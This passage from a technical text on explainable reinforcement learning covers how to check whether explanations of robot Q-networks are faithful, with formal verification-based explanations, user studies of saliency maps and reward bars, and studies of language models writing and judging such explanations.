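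Q-values are just as unreliable for the artificial scans that some explanation methods create, such as the mixtures of readings used to compute Shapley values. A developer can measure how far each artificial scan is from the nearest recorded one and compare this with the usual distance between recorded scans. The developer can also give the scan to several networks trained from different random seeds. If the networks agree on real scans but not on the artificial one, their outputs for it are probably due to chance in training. Building scans from virtual obstacles, as Remman and Lekkas did, rules out impossible combinations of readings, but the robot may still have rarely met the resulting scene in training.

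### A faithful explanation of a wrong value

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to choose which of four objects to attack in a simple strategy game. The agent had a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, and the researchers displayed these values as bars. The bars for damage to friendly forts were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly object if it had another option.

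The explanation was faithful because the bars correctly showed the network's values, but those values were too pessimistic for the trained agent. The agent had learned by Sarsa, whose targets include the random actions of exploration, and some of those actions hit friendly objects. Exploration stopped after training, but the values still included the damage it would have caused. Ordinary Q-learning avoids this error because its target assumes that the agent takes the best action next.

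Suppose a robot stops at a doorway and an explanation attributes the stop to an expected collision. The developer can check the network's collision value by forcing the robot through the doorway many times, but has to examine the network itself to check the explanation. If the collision value is strongly negative but the robot hardly ever crashes, the explanation is faithful and the network is wrong. The explanation is unfaithful if the collision value is near zero and the robot stops for another reason, even if the doorway is dangerous.

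### Four checks on an explanation method

A quick way to test a method's faithfulness is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and explain the same scan again. If the scores hardly change, they describe the scan rather than what the network learned. A method that always highlights the nearest obstacle would fail this test, even if its maps looked sensible. Passing is much weaker evidence, because an inaccurate method's scores can also change when the weights do.

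The test can also show which parts of the network an explanation leaves out. The attention branch that Maruyama and colleagues attached to their Q-network does not use the network's decision layers, so randomising those layers would change the robot's turns but not the attention map, unless someone retrained the branch.

Next, the developer can remove the inputs that the explanation marks as important. Suppose the Q-value for turning left is 0.5 higher than for turning right. Removing the box with the highest importance score reduces this gap by 0.4, while removing other objects of similar size reduces it by 0.02 on average. This supports the explanation. The change in the gap is a better measure than whether the action changes, because almost any change to the input can reverse a near-tie, while a large gap can shrink considerably without changing the action.

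Repeating the analysis on networks trained from different seeds shows whether a finding comes from the training set-up or from one network. If the explanations differ, the networks may have learned different rules, or the explanation method may be unstable. Running the method several times on the same network helps to tell which. An explanation that applies to only one network can still be correct, and the developer may need it if that network is faulty.

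The most demanding check is to plant a known fault and see whether the method reveals it. For example, the developer could add a small reward for every left turn and train a new policy. Separate Q-values for each part of the reward should show that this reward is the cause. Shapley values might miss it, because they do not attribute a constant preference to any sensor reading.

Ideally, someone who does not know which network is faulty should examine it alongside a normal one, so that the test also reveals false alarms. Olson and colleagues ran a similar test with their agent that could not see its own ship. Planted faults are often simpler than real ones, so finding them is encouraging but does not prove that the explanation would reveal real faults.

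### Formal explanations over several steps

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, use verification to produce explanations that come with a proof. They look for a set of inputs E that is enough to determine the action. If v is the real observation and a is the action the robot took, E must satisfy this condition:

for every permitted observation x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, the network chooses a

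An explanation is minimal if none of its inputs can be left out, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer inputs. A proven explanation can directly expose a fault. If the explanation for driving forward omits the front laser reading, the robot would drive forward whatever that reading was, within the permitted range.

For a sequence of decisions, the set can contain inputs from every step. Bassan and colleagues used a TurtleBot with the same nine inputs and three actions as Amir and colleagues' verification study, so a turn only shifts most of the laser readings by one place. Fixing a reading in one scan therefore usually fixes it in the next, and the explanation does not need to include it twice.

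Of the four methods compared for finding these explanations, the simplest gives the solver a linked copy of the network for every step. Another explains each step separately and combines the results, ignoring the links between scans. An incremental method starts with the first step and works forward. At each step it has already guaranteed the earlier actions, so the solver needs only one copy of the network at a time.

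The reverse method looks for small sets of inputs that could change an action, then works backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow that change. Any valid explanation must contain at least one input from each of these sets, because otherwise all the inputs in one set would be free to vary and the action could change. The program therefore chooses the smallest collection of inputs that includes at least one from every set.

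The researchers tested the methods on 100 small PPO networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. They recorded runs of six to eight steps and explained each full run and every shorter opening part of it, which gave 647 sequences. The solver had three hours per step. The table shows the results of the search for minimum explanations.

| Method | Average number of inputs | Average time | Sequences solved |
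|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at once | 6 | 2,228 seconds | 27.1% |
| Each step separately | 17 | 77 seconds | 100% |
| Incremental | 6 | 637 seconds | 28.8% |
| Reverse | 5 | 267 seconds | 96.8% |

The averages include only solved sequences, so they probably leave out the hardest cases for the methods that solved fewer than 30%. Explaining each step separately is fast but does not guarantee the smallest set. An eight-step run has 72 inputs, but the reverse method's largest explanation contained only 10. If a developer accepts a minimal explanation, the incremental method solves 97.1% of sequences, with explanations averaging six inputs.

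In a second task, an agent crossed a grid. The reverse method took an average of 39 seconds to find an explanation, and the explanations had an average of seven inputs. For one eight-step run, five inputs were enough to guarantee the whole path: part of the agent's location at the start and one obstacle sensor in the sixth step.

Bassan and colleagues also tested SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. Each method chose as many inputs as the formal explanation contained, and the researchers then checked whether fixing those inputs guaranteed the robot's actions. For single TurtleBot decisions, 23% of SHAP's sets and 20% of LIME's guaranteed the action. For sequences of two or more steps, neither method exceeded 2.1%.

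This result shows that a developer should not assume the highest-scoring readings are enough to explain a turn. The scores may still be right in other respects, since SHAP is designed to divide credit among inputs, not to find a set that determines the action. The formal guarantee is stricter than a developer may need, because it can cover combinations of readings that no real room would produce. Ruling these out could make the explanation smaller.

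Several things limit the method's scale. Verification time can grow exponentially with the network's size. The number of possible input sets also grows exponentially, and in the worst case the reverse search grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method also needs a mathematical description of how each observation leads to the next. To keep this simple on the TurtleBot, the researchers considered only sequences in which every step, except possibly the last, was a turn.

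The method would also work on a small Q-network, since the solver only has to check which output is highest. It would prove which inputs determine the action, but not that the Q-values are correct.

### Whether explanations help people

Anderson and colleagues tested their strategy-game agent on 124 people without a background in AI. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, the reward bars, or both. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and saw the explanation for each one only after predicting it. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

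People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Across the groups, reward bars significantly improved the descriptions, but the benefit of saliency maps did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Only eight participants noticed that the agent was too pessimistic about damaging friendly objects, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Two thirds of those who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps.

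The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve over time in any group. For three decisions, the people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw neither made the best. Some participants tried to consider every map and bar when a simple rule would have worked. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

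Someone who can describe an agent therefore can't necessarily predict what it will do. Developers should choose an explanation that suits the suspected fault instead of displaying everything available. Other studies suggest that the best format depends on the question. Redrawn images helped Olson's participants find an agent's blind spot, while videos worked best when Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal.

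### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn scores and recorded runs into readable text. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on PPO agents for Cart-Pole and the spacecraft landing task LunarLander. They gave each model the agent's situation and action, a description of the task, and feature attributions from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one.

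Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness, meaning whether it makes sense given the physics and the agent's goal. They also scored fidelity, meaning whether it mentions the inputs with the highest attribution scores. On LunarLander, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness when it only reasoned step by step, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 0.48. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised GPT-4o's score to 1.84, while fine-tuning on 500 examples raised LLaMA's to 1.90. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 2.00 without revision or fine-tuning.

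Better language models can eliminate most of the errors in reasoning, but a perfect fidelity score shows only that an explanation matches the Integrated Gradients scores, not that it is faithful to the network. If those scores highlight the wrong laser reading, a fluent explanation of the wrong cause can still get a perfect fidelity score.

The researchers also asked three language models to judge the explanations. The models' majority verdict on soundness agreed with the experts' score in 76% of cases, but they recognised only 66% of the unsound explanations and just one of the 12 that were partly sound. They tended to miss gaps in fluent explanations that were partly correct. When Belouadah and colleagues added more explanations with errors to the test, the models detected 76 of the 95 unsound ones.

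In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for evaluating explanations of failures and applied it to deep Q-networks. They collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, and 44 from LunarLander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure, and GPT-5 rated the explanations on six measures, including correctness, helpfulness and conciseness. Short prompts produced better explanations than prompts with the full documentation, mainly because the answers were more concise and followed the instructions more closely.

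The researchers tested whether the models relied on prior knowledge of LunarLander by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers describing each situation. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. This suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had partly relied on prior knowledge. But such knowledge can be accurate and useful, so the drop does not prove that it had caused errors in their explanations. The differences were also modest, GPT-5 rated its own explanations along with the others, and only one person checked the ratings.

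A more basic limitation for debugging is that the language models received the situations and actions, and for LunarLander the rewards, but not the network or its Q-values. They could explain how the spacecraft crashed, but not what the Q-network computed when it selected an engine to fire. Similarly, a language model given only a robot's log could correctly report that the robot turned into a wall without identifying whether a wrong Q-value or a missing sensor reading caused the turn.

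A developer can still use the text to form hypotheses. If it attributes a left turn to a box on the right, the developer can ask the language model what the robot would do without the box, then run the Q-network on the changed scene to check the answer.
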